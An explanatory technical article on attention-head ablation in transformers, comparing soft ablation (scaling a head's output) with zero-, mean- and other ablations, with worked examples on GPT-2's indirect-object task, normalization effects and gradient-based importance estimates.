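# Soft ablation of attention heads: shrinking a head's output compared with zero-ablation and mean-ablation

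## Attention heads and what it means to ablate one

An attention head is one of the small parallel units that carry information from one word of a text to another in a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 heads, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation*). To find out what one head contributes, researchers suppress it and measure how the model's predictions change. They call this ablation. Zero-ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, mean-ablation replaces it with its average, and soft ablation only shrinks it.

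The example used here is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". It comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which was built from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The correct answer is whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues traced most of GPT-2 small's performance on the task to 26 heads, and much later work on ablation uses the same heads because their functions are already known.

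### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

Inside the model, every token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts out encoding the token and its place in the text, and each layer adds to it, first through an attention layer and then through a small feed-forward network known as an MLP. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at position $t$ and layer $l$ as

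$$z_t^{l} = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l},$$

where $a$ is the attention layer's contribution and $m$ the MLP's. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers read from it by multiplying it with a matrix, and they write to it by adding a vector. After the last layer a normalization step rescales the stream, and a final matrix turns it into logits.

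An MLP processes each position separately, so only attention heads can move information between positions. In the example, they have to move the name "Mary" from the second position to the last, where the model makes its prediction.

### Inside one head

A head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. The query at position $i$ meets the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ in a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Softmax turns these products, after some rescaling, into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, and a further matrix, the output projection, maps the average back to the width of the residual stream:

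$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, r_i.$$

An ablation changes the head's output vector $h_i$. The queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them.

Three heads in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues call name-mover heads, illustrate both halves. At the final "to", they put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, "Mary" in the example. To check that the heads copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's value and output matrices alone and converted the result to logits. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

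Most code stacks the $r$ vectors of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's vector by its own block of the matrix and adding the results. A layer's attention output is therefore a sum of head outputs, and *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) notes that zeroing one term leaves the other heads in that layer unchanged.

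The code has to ablate a head before the layer's output projection mixes it with the others. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited an existing program that was supposed to zero one head but instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after the projection. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects it measured had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

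### The experiment

In a basic ablation experiment, the researcher runs the model twice on the same inputs, the second time with one head's output overwritten, and compares the scores. The weights stay the same. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, require that the ablated model differ from the original only in the value of the chosen component. Later layers still apply the same functions, but to a different residual stream, so their outputs also change, and the ablation score includes all of these downstream effects. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes ablation from a milder procedure that reweights a head's direct contribution to the final logits and leaves the residual stream unchanged.

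Ablating a head gives more direct evidence of its role than reading its attention weights. Early studies relied on the weights, but Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how researchers lost confidence in that approach after finding that very different attention patterns could give the same prediction, and that tokens with high weights often mattered little. Ablation also takes little enough compute to repeat on a large scale, as researchers have done since the head-pruning work of 2019. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, ran more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 transformers.

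Experiments also differ in how many token positions they change. Wang and colleagues ablate a head at particular positions. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* scales the head at every position, because information it writes early in the text can later reach the prediction through another layer.

### Scores

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token, averaged over examples. Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Li and Janson use a variant that compares the ablated model with the intact model's predictions, right or wrong, and they call the increase the ablation loss gap.

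Accuracy is the share of examples on which the model's first choice is correct. Logit difference, the usual score on the IOI task, is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

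These scores can give quite different impressions of the same model. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but that probability averaged only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because the right name there has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just "John".

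Accuracy can also miss the effects of an ablation. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on Huang's addition problems, so no ablation could lower its score. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where a model can lose much of its confidence before its first choice changes. The log-probability of the right answer, which is the loss with its sign reversed, still varied by degrees on both tasks. Accuracy's insensitivity matters more for soft ablation than for the other methods, because slightly weakening a head may well cause a change too small to flip any answer.

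A fall in the score also has to be compared with a baseline, because removing almost any head does some damage. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effect on one half of the copying data and tested them on the other half. Ablating them one at a time lowered the score by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five. This is good evidence that the heads matter, but it is less clear that they matter for copying in particular. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139 nats, a margin that chance could plausibly produce (p = 0.078), and in a larger rerun the margin shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274).

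### What goes in place of the output

The methods differ in the vector they put where $h(x)$, the head's output on input $x$, used to be.

| Method | Replacement for $h(x)$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | $0$ | What if the head writes nothing? |
| Mean-ablation | average of $h$ over a reference distribution | What if the head writes only what stays the same across inputs? |
| Resample-ablation | $h(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random | What if the head writes another input's content? |
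| Counterfactual ablation | $h(x^*)$, with $x^*$ a matched, altered input | What if only the task-relevant detail is wrong? |
| Optimal ablation | the constant $a^*$ with the lowest expected loss | How well can the model do with the best fixed vector? |
| Soft ablation | $s\,h(x)$, with $0<s<1$ | What if the head writes the same thing more weakly? |

Under zero-ablation, a name-mover head at the final "to" adds neither "Mary" nor any signal that a name should come next. This removes the head's output completely, but zero has no special status for the network. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on the head's average output as a built-in constant, and they found zero-ablation noisy in practice. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zero-ablation but presents it as a test of how sensitive a model is to losing a head, not as the one correct way to measure the head's effect.

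Mean-ablation leaves that constant in place. The reference distribution, the set of inputs averaged over, determines what else it keeps. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Their average still carries the information that a name comes next, but not which name. Had they averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, the replacement would also have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which helps to solve the task. Zero- and mean-ablation can give different results about which heads matter.

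Resample-ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another sentence, which might push the prediction strongly toward "Alice". Results from a single replacement are noisy, so McGrath and colleagues, who applied the method to whole attention layers, used replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

Counterfactual ablation uses another sentence chosen to change a specific property of the original. "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" differs from the original by one word, and its answer is "John". The rest of the sentence is unchanged, so a change in the score suggests that the ablated component tracks who gives and who receives. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list edits that isolate other properties, and note that replacing all three names helps find every component involved. They call this matched replacement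 "resample ablation", as does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Li and Janson use that name only for random draws, which is clearer.

Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's own proposal, inserts one fixed vector for all inputs and chooses it to minimize the expected loss. No formula gives that vector, so it has to be found numerically. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts the vector by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. In principle, no other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower expected loss, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture.

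Soft ablation scales down a head's output without adding anything new. The name-mover head still writes "Mary", but at a fraction $s$ of its usual strength. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* implements ordinary ablation as a gate that multiplies each head's output by 1 or 0. In soft ablation, the gate can take any value in between.

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement doesn't depend on the input, and partial if it still can. Zero-, mean-, resample- and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the altered sentence shares most of its words with the original. Soft ablation is partial because the output still points toward "Mary" for any $s$ above zero, so a score after soft ablation doesn't estimate how the model would do without the head's information.

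Researchers also occasionally add random noise to a component. Another occasional method, uniform-attention ablation, gives equal weight to every position a head can attend to, so the head still writes an average of their values.

### The scale factor

Soft ablation multiplies a head's output by a fraction $s$. At $s = 1$ the head is intact, at $s = 0.7$ its output is 30% smaller, and at $s = 0$ this is the same as zero-ablation.

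Papers differ on whether $\alpha$ is the factor that multiplies a head's output or the fraction of the output removed. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) multiplies head outputs by $\alpha$ and treats $\alpha = 0$ as full ablation, so its $\alpha$ is the same as $s$. It classes this scaling as a "soft" intervention, along with changes to the attention scores, and two of its three settings, 1.5 and 2.0, strengthen the head. Gong and colleagues instead write gradual ablation as $(1-\alpha)h$, so $\alpha$ is the fraction removed. An $\alpha$ of 0.8 would leave four fifths of the head's output under the first convention and one fifth under the second.

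*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) defines a third scale, the "corruption fraction" $k$. It also runs from 0 to 1, but it moves a component's activation from its value on one prompt to its value on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. At $k = 1$, the activation equals its value on the partner prompt, not zero. At $k = 0.5$, it is midway between the two values, which is generally not half of either, so no fixed formula converts $k$ into $s$.

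## The mathematics of shrinking a head's output

Zero-ablation, mean-ablation and soft ablation are settings of a single formula. Take a fixed vector $b$, the baseline, and a scale factor $s$ between 0 and 1. The head's new output is

$$h' = b + s\,(h-b) = s\,h + (1-s)\,b.$$

The head's output is unchanged at $s = 1$ and equals the baseline at $s = 0$. For values of $s$ between 0 and 1, it lies on the straight line joining the original output and the baseline.

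| Method | Baseline $b$ | Factor $s$ | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Soft ablation | $0$ | between 0 and 1 | $s\,h$ |
| Mean-ablation | mean $\mu$ | $0$ | $\mu$ |
| Shrinking toward the mean | mean $\mu$ | between 0 and 1 | $\mu + s\,(h-\mu)$ |

Researchers rarely use the last option, but it helps to explain what soft ablation does.

The same mixture appears elsewhere under other names. Li and Janson write it as $\alpha A(x) + (1-\alpha)a$, so their $\alpha$ is $s$. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, define a "soft interchange intervention" whose baseline is the component's value on a different input. In Ahmad and colleagues' version, the corruption fraction $k$ is $1-s$ and $b$ is the value on the partner prompt.

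When a researcher scales several heads at once, $h$ could mean either a head's output in the intact run or the output it computes from inputs that other interventions have already altered. Arora and colleagues define it as the second. If the code halves one head in layer 3 and another in layer 7, the layer-7 head computes its output from inputs that reflect the change in layer 3, and the code then halves that output. The distinction doesn't affect zero- and mean-ablation because they overwrite whatever the head computes.

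### The constant part and the varying part

Any head output splits into an average and a deviation from it:

$$h(x) = \mu + v(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over the reference distribution and $v$ averages to zero. For a name-mover head and a reference distribution of sentences with random names, $\mu$ carries roughly the information that a name comes next, and $v$ carries which name.

Mean-ablation removes $v$ and keeps $\mu$. Soft ablation shrinks both, to $s\mu + sv$. Rearranging the terms separates the two effects:

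$$s\mu + s v = (\mu + s v) - (1-s)\mu.$$

Multiplying a head's output by $s$ is equivalent to shrinking it toward its mean $\mu$ by the same factor, then subtracting $(1-s)\mu$, which is the same vector on every input. Like zero-ablation, soft ablation therefore has the fault of removing a constant that later components may rely on, though it removes only part of it. At $s = 0.7$ it removes 30% of that constant, so a lower score may reflect the missing constant, the weaker input-dependent signal, or both.

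Nor is soft ablation always the milder intervention. Let $V$ be the average squared length of $v$. Mean-ablation moves the head's output by an average squared distance of $V$, and soft ablation moves it by

$$(1-s)^2\left(\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + V\right).$$

Halving the head's output moves it exactly as far as mean-ablation does if the squared length of the mean is three times $V$, and further if the mean is longer.

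The mean of $h$ is the constant closest to $h$ in average squared distance. Li and Janson show that it is also the best constant for the model's predictions if they depend linearly on $h$, the coefficients are independent of $h$, and the loss is squared distance. They add that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice in a strongly nonlinear model, which is why the constant is optimized instead.

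Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, works out how the best constant differs from the mean when the loss curves. Asiaee's calculation concerns single units in a network. Suppose unit activation $a_i$ on example $i$ has loss slope $g_i$ and curvature $k_i$. Replacing the activation with $c$ then costs about

$$g_i(c-a_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}k_i(c-a_i)^2,$$

averaged over the examples. As long as the curvatures have a positive sum, the cheapest constant is

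$$c^* = \frac{\sum_i k_i a_i - \sum_i g_i}{\sum_i k_i}.$$

This constant equals the ordinary mean if every slope is zero and every curvature is the same. Otherwise, examples with higher loss curvature get more weight, and the slopes shift the constant toward values that lower the loss.

Asiaee also proves that fixing a unit at a constant is equivalent to deleting it and adding the constant's contribution to the next layer's bias, a vector that the layer adds on every input. By the same argument, one can delete a mean-ablated head and add $\mu$ to the attention layer's output bias. This works only if $\mu$ is the same at every position. Li and Janson use 20,000 samples to compute a separate mean for each token position, and a single bias vector can't store these means. A soft-ablated head has to stay in the model because its output still depends on the input.

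### What a shrunken output still carries

With a constant baseline, the formula gives a total ablation, one whose replacement ignores the input, only at $s = 0$. For any $s$ above zero the ablation is partial, and anyone who knows $b$ and $s$ can recover the original output exactly:

$$h = b + \frac{h'-b}{s}.$$

A later component with weights $1/s$ times as large would read the same signal as before. In exact arithmetic, soft ablation therefore deletes no information about the input, but it may still disrupt later components by giving them an output of unusual size.

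An unchanged score after soft ablation therefore doesn't show that the head is irrelevant. Suppose a name-mover head runs at half strength and GPT-2 small still predicts "Mary". The head may contribute nothing, half its output may be enough to keep "Mary" ahead of "John", or later layers may compensate for the loss. An unchanged score after total ablation is stronger evidence that the head is irrelevant, though later layers can compensate in that case too.

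The guarantee that optimal ablation has the lowest expected loss covers only total ablations, so it also doesn't apply to soft ablation. When $s$ is close to 1, soft ablation does almost no damage and can easily have a lower loss than the best constant. When $s$ is small, it may have a higher loss because it removes most of $\mu$. Its loss is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss that results from removing the head's information.

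### Factors close to zero

Multiplying a head's output by 0.00001 is soft ablation by definition, but in practice it gives the same result as zero-ablation. Later layers receive one hundred-thousandth of the head's usual signal, and nothing in an ordinary forward pass multiplies it back up by 100,000.

Rounding often removes even that small contribution. Many models run in 16-bit arithmetic, which stores only two or three significant decimal digits. Neighboring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart in float16 and 0.008 apart in bfloat16. Suppose one entry of the residual stream is 1 and the head would normally add 1 to it. At $s = 0.00001$ the head adds 0.00001, and both formats round the sum to 1. In this example, the head's contribution disappears once $s$ is below about 0.0005 in float16 or 0.004 in bfloat16.

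Float16 can also lose the contribution before the addition. Its smallest positive number is about 0.00000006, so a head entry of 0.002 multiplied by 0.00001 becomes zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, values just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to 1 raises the result by about 84 of these steps. Part of the contribution can also remain in 16-bit arithmetic where the stream's entry is close to zero. If rounding removes the contribution from every entry, the result no longer depends on the head's input, and the ablation is total in practice.

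### A later unit with a threshold

Later components don't respond to a head's output in proportion to its size. Suppose a head's output $h$ is 5 on half the inputs and 3 on the other half, and a later unit computes $\max(0, h-2)$, which is zero until $h$ passes 2. The task depends on the gap between the unit's outputs in the two cases.

| Intervention | Head outputs | Unit outputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
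| None | 5 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 2 |
| Soft ablation, $s = 0.8$ | 4 and 2.4 | 2 and 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Soft ablation, $s = 0.5$ | 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Soft ablation, $s = 0.1$ | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Halfway to the mean | 4.5 and 3.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 1 |
| Mean-ablation | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| Zero-ablation | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Down to $s = 2/3$, the gap is $2s$, so it shrinks in proportion to $s$. Below $2/3$, the smaller output no longer reaches the threshold and the gap is $5s - 2$, so it shrinks two and a half times as fast. It reaches zero at $s = 0.4$ and stays at zero for smaller $s$.

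Halving the head's output and moving it halfway to the mean both cut the difference between its two outputs from 2 to 1. The unit passes on all of that difference after the move toward the mean, but only half of it after halving. The extra loss under soft ablation comes entirely from shrinking the constant part of the output, which lowers the average from 4 to 2.

At $s = 0.1$ the head's outputs still differ, but the unit's outputs don't. A component that read the head directly, without a threshold, could still use the difference. How much a given $s$ removes therefore depends on the later components as well as on the head. If the unit's threshold were 4, $s = 0.8$ would be enough to make the unit's outputs equal.

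Mean-ablation and zero-ablation both close the gap, but the unit outputs 2, its average, after mean-ablation and 0 after zero-ablation. Any later component that depends on the unit being active would therefore lose that input only under zero-ablation.

### Normalization

Most current models rescale the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP reads it. GPT-2's version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned weights. Because of the division, each component's contribution to the rescaled stream depends on all the others.

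Suppose, as a simplification, that normalization only divides the sum of all components' outputs by its length. If the head writes $(0, 4)$ and the other components together write $(3, 0)$, the sum $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so later layers receive $(0.6, 0.8)$. Halving the head's output changes the sum to $(3, 2)$, which has length $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.61$, so later layers receive about $(0.83, 0.55)$. The head's part has fallen to 69% of its old value rather than 50%, and the other components' part has risen by 39% even though their output is unchanged.

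At $s = 0.8$ the head keeps 91% of its old value and the other components gain 14%. At $s = 0$ the head's part is gone and the others gain 67%. Normalization partly undoes the shrinking and amplifies the other components. If they favor "John", their effect toward the wrong name also grows.

In the extreme case, the head writes the entire stream. Dividing $s\,h$ by its own length gives the same vector for every $s$ above zero, so soft ablation has no effect at all and zero-ablation removes everything. (Real implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, which matters only at minute values of $s$.)

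The distortion is usually much smaller for a single head in a large model. If the head's output is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and a tenth as long, halving it leaves it with 50.2% of its old value and raises the other contributions by only 0.4%. The distortion matters mainly for heads with unusually large outputs and for experiments that shrink many heads together.

Some analyses avoid the problem by holding the divisor fixed. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) treats the standard deviation as a constant, which makes LayerNorm linear without changing the result of the original run. In the example, the divisor would stay at 5, later layers would receive $(0.6, 0.4)$, and the head's part would fall by exactly half. The reweighting in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* also avoids the problem because it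 acts after the final normalization, so a weight of 0.5 halves a head's direct contribution exactly. Soft ablation in the residual stream changes both the divisor and the outputs of later layers.

### The slope at full strength

Let $L(s)$ be the loss on one input when the head's output is multiplied by $s$. Soft ablation with a single factor measures one point on this curve. The slope at $s = 1$ shows how the loss responds to a small reduction in that output.

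The gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ lists how fast the loss changes with each entry of the head's output. Scaling moves every entry in proportion to its own size, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{ds}\bigg|_{s=1} = h \cdot \nabla_h L,$$

the output times the gradient, summed over token positions if the experiment scales the head at all of them. For a general baseline, $h - b$ takes the place of $h$. Arora and colleagues use the same quantity, with the component's value on another input as the baseline, under its usual name, input-times-gradient. One forward and one backward pass produce it for every head in the model, where separate ablations would take a forward pass per head.

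Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, built a widely used importance score on this slope. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, equal to 1 for an intact head and 0 for a removed one, and defined the head's importance as

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,h(x)\cdot\nabla_h L(x)\right|.$$

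The mask is the same as the scale factor. The experiments set it only to 0 or 1, but taking a derivative treats it as continuous, so the score describes the effect of an infinitesimal soft ablation.

When the lowest-scoring heads were removed first, a translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT, an early language model, about 40%, with no noticeable drop in performance. Ordering the heads by the measured effect of zeroing each one alone was slower and gave worse results. This comparison involved removing many heads together, so it doesn't show that the slope is more accurate than direct measurement for the effect of zeroing a single head.

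Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial, because large positive and large negative slopes from different inputs otherwise cancel. Training makes some cancellation likely. Apart from any bias, multiplying a head's output by $s$ is the same as multiplying its output projection $W_O$ by $s$, and training adjusts $W_O$ until small changes to it no longer lower the average loss. In a fully trained model, ignoring any penalty on large weights, the average slope at $s = 1$ should therefore be close to zero on text like the training data, even for an important head.

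The choice of $s$ depends on whether the average slope is zero. If it is, the effect of mild shrinking comes mainly from the curvature and grows with $(1-s)^2$. If the curve were a perfect parabola, $s = 0.9$ would have 1% of the effect of zero-ablation and $s = 0.5$ would have 25%. On a narrow task such as IOI, the average slope may not be zero, and mild shrinking may produce a much larger share of the effect of zero-ablation.

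Taking absolute values also prevents a head's opposite effects on different inputs from canceling in the score. Suppose a head lowers the loss by one nat on half the inputs and raises it by one nat on the other half, and the loss changes linearly as the head's output is scaled down. The head's importance score is 1, although removing it leaves the average loss unchanged.

*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) uses the same score and proves an upper bound on the increase in loss for any set of mask values. The bound has a first-order part built from the scores and a quadratic part that depends on the sizes of the output projection and the heads' activations. The paper also points out that two heads with very different attention patterns can have similar scores if their outputs are comparable.

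### From the slope to the full effect

A single slope can't account for a curve that bends, but all the slopes between 0 and 1 together can. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$L(1) - L(0) = \int_0^1 \frac{dL}{ds}\,ds = \int_0^1 h\cdot\nabla_{h'}L\,\Big|_{h'=sh}\,ds.$$

The left side is the effect of zero-ablation with its sign reversed. Each value of $s$ on the right side contributes a gradient from a soft-ablated model. The identity is exact for any curve that is smooth or has a finite number of kinks.

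The threshold example confirms this. When the head outputs 5, the later unit computes $\max(0, 5s-2)$. The slope is 5 from $s = 0.4$ to $s = 1$ and zero below that, so the integral is $5 \times 0.6 = 3$, which equals the unit's loss under zero-ablation. Using only the slope at $s = 1$ would give a predicted loss of 5. When the head outputs 3, the integral is 1 and the loss predicted from the slope at $s = 1$ is 3.

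Averaging gradients along such a path is called integrated gradients, and researchers had applied it to parts of transformers by 2020. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) compared a head's attention weights with a baseline of zero and described this as simulating the pruning of the head. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) raised single MLP neurons from zero to their full value and added up the resulting changes in the probability of the correct answer. *Thinking Sparks!* averages gradients at evenly spaced points on a path between activations on two different prompts, and uses these averages to select the connections for its circuits.

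For a single head, one run with the head zeroed gives the exact value that integration takes more compute to obtain. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that a ten-step integral for every head takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models of 8 billion parameters or more. The path also shows where between $s = 1$ and $s = 0$ the loss changes. A loss that rises mostly between $s = 1$ and $s = 0.8$ suggests that later layers need the head near full strength, while one that stays flat until $s = 0.2$ suggests that a weak signal is enough for them.

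Taking the gradient at one well-chosen point can recover much of the accuracy. If the curve is a parabola, the slope at $s = 0.5$ equals the full effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tested the corresponding idea for swaps between two inputs and found that gradients taken at the midpoint came close to the full effect. On mirrored sets of examples, gradients at the starting point had about twice the error, in the opposite direction. But the midpoint doesn't help if the curve has a sharp threshold. For the head output of 5 in the example, the slope at $s = 0.5$ is still 5, so the prediction is as wrong as before.

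### When the straight line fails

Linear extrapolation assumes that the slope at full strength stays constant down to zero, so that soft ablation at $s$ has $1-s$ times the effect of zero-ablation. This assumption fails when the response has a threshold or is saturated, meaning it has already leveled off at full strength. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses a function that is 0 at an input of 0 and 1 at an input of 2, but has zero slope at 2. One such function is $1-\max(0, 1-x)$. Extrapolating from the slope at 2 predicts that removing the input has no effect. Halving the input does leave the output unchanged, but removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0.

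Saturation can be severe in deep networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled down the brightness of input images to Inception, an image-recognition network, and compared its internal activations with those for the full-brightness image. In the deepest layer it examined, the direction of the activations barely changed once the scale passed 0.6. The experiment scaled the inputs of an image model, so it doesn't show how flat such curves are for attention heads.

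Cancellation causes a different error. A head affects the prediction directly, through what it writes to the final residual stream, and indirectly, through the later components that read its output. If the two effects are large and opposite, a small error in estimating either one can be large relative to their sum. *AtP* (2024) found this among components whose importance the gradient estimates had badly underestimated. In two of the worst cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. To stop the opposing effects from canceling, the paper blocked the gradient through one later layer at a time and averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

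Zhang and Wang measured how far the straight-line estimate, known as attribution patching when the baseline comes from another input, departs from the true effect. They expand the error for a change $\delta$ in the component's output as

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{a smaller remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss or score curves. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error on the IOI task was 18% of the range of true effects in GPT-2 and 20% in Llama-3.1-8B. It reached 69% on factual recall in Pythia-410M, a small open model.

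Such errors can change a head's rank. One of GPT-2's duplicate-token heads, which detect that a name has occurred before, was the 7th most important by its true effect. The straight-line estimate of that effect was 4.4 times too small, which put the head 27th. Adding the quadratic term raised the head to 12th.

Soft ablation changes the output by $\delta = -(1-s)h$, so the linear term of the expansion is proportional to $1-s$ and the quadratic term to $(1-s)^2$. The relative error of the linear estimate therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to $1-s$. Where the quadratic term is small, the relative error for a 10% reduction should be about a tenth of that for complete removal.

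A quadratic correction can increase the error when the change is large. On IOI in Pythia-410M, it raised Zhang and Wang's error from 22% to 47%. Dividing the path into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%.

Attention and the MLPs, rather than normalization, seem to cause much of the error in straight-line estimates. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared GPT-2 small with a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm and found that the estimates were no more accurate without it. The test covered changes to the whole residual stream, where these estimates are especially inaccurate. Zhang and Wang likewise attribute most of the error to the response of the downstream network. In their measurements, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

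If the straight line held on both sides of $s = 1$, strengthening and weakening the same heads would move a score in opposite directions. *Thinking Sparks!* scaled one group of heads in a mathematics model up and down. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose both times, from 56% to 60% at $s = 1.3$ and to 63% at $s = 0.5$. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, accuracy fell both times. At $s = 0.5$ it dropped from 13.3% to 3.3%, a difference of only three answers because AIME has 30 problems.

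## Where in the head the factor is applied

So far, $s$ has multiplied a head's finished output. Researchers can also apply a small factor to the queries, keys or values inside the head, usually by scaling the matrix that produces them. Scaling the values has the same effect as scaling the output. Scaling the queries or keys changes where the head attends, and the head still produces output even when the factor is zero.

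### Values and output

The values enter the output through a weighted sum, so a factor shared by all of them comes out in front:

$$W_O\sum_j A_{ij}\,(s\,v_j) = s\,W_O\sum_j A_{ij}v_j = s\,h_i.$$

Multiplying a head's values by $s$ changes its output from $h_i$ to $s\,h_i$. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ stay the same because they depend only on the queries and keys. Multiplying the head's block of the output projection by $s$, or all its attention weights after the softmax, has the same effect. Applying more than one of these factors compounds the reduction, so scaling both the values and the output projection by 0.1 leaves a hundredth of the output.

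If the factor applies to only some tokens, the head's output is no longer $s\,h_i$. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) uses an adjustable factor to suppress the weights of image tokens in CLIP, a model that links images and text. The other tokens then make up a larger share of the head's output.

A value bias can also break the equality. GPT-2 adds a bias vector $b_V$ to every value, and multiplying only the value matrix by $s$ leaves that bias at full strength. Since the attention weights sum to one, the head then writes $s\,h_i + (1-s)\,W_O b_V$, which shrinks toward $W_O b_V$ instead of zero as $s$ decreases.

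A second problem arises with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained models in which 32 heads share four sets of keys and values, so applying a factor to one value matrix would shrink eight heads at once. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) avoids both problems by zeroing the head's own slice of the input to the output projection.

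### Queries and keys

The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $e_{ij} = q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ already scales the score by a fixed factor. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, added this scaling because large dot products were suspected of leaving the softmax with extremely small gradients.

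Multiplying the queries by $s$ multiplies every score by $s$. The new attention weights are

$$A^{(s)}_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,s e_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\,s e_{ik}}} = \frac{A_{ij}^{\,s}}{\sum_k A_{ik}^{\,s}}.$$

Each original weight is now raised to the power $s$, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. A token with 16 times the weight of another has 4 times its weight at $s = 0.5$ and 1.3 times at $s = 0.1$. At $s = 0$ every visible token has the same weight, and the head writes the plain average of their values:

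$$h_i^{(0)} = W_O\,\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j\le i} v_j.$$

Uniform-attention ablation multiplies a head's queries or keys by a very small factor, which makes its attention weights almost equal. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, call it "undifferentiated attention" and show that scaling the keys has the same effect as scaling the queries. In their attention maps, a factor of 0.5 left part of the original pattern, 0.001 made the weights nearly equal, and $10^{-10}$ made them effectively equal.

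Here too, scaling the scores is safer than scaling the weight matrices. GPT-2's queries and keys have biases that a factor on the matrices would not scale. Some newer models, including Qwen3, normalize each query and key before the dot product, which cancels a factor on the matrices almost completely.

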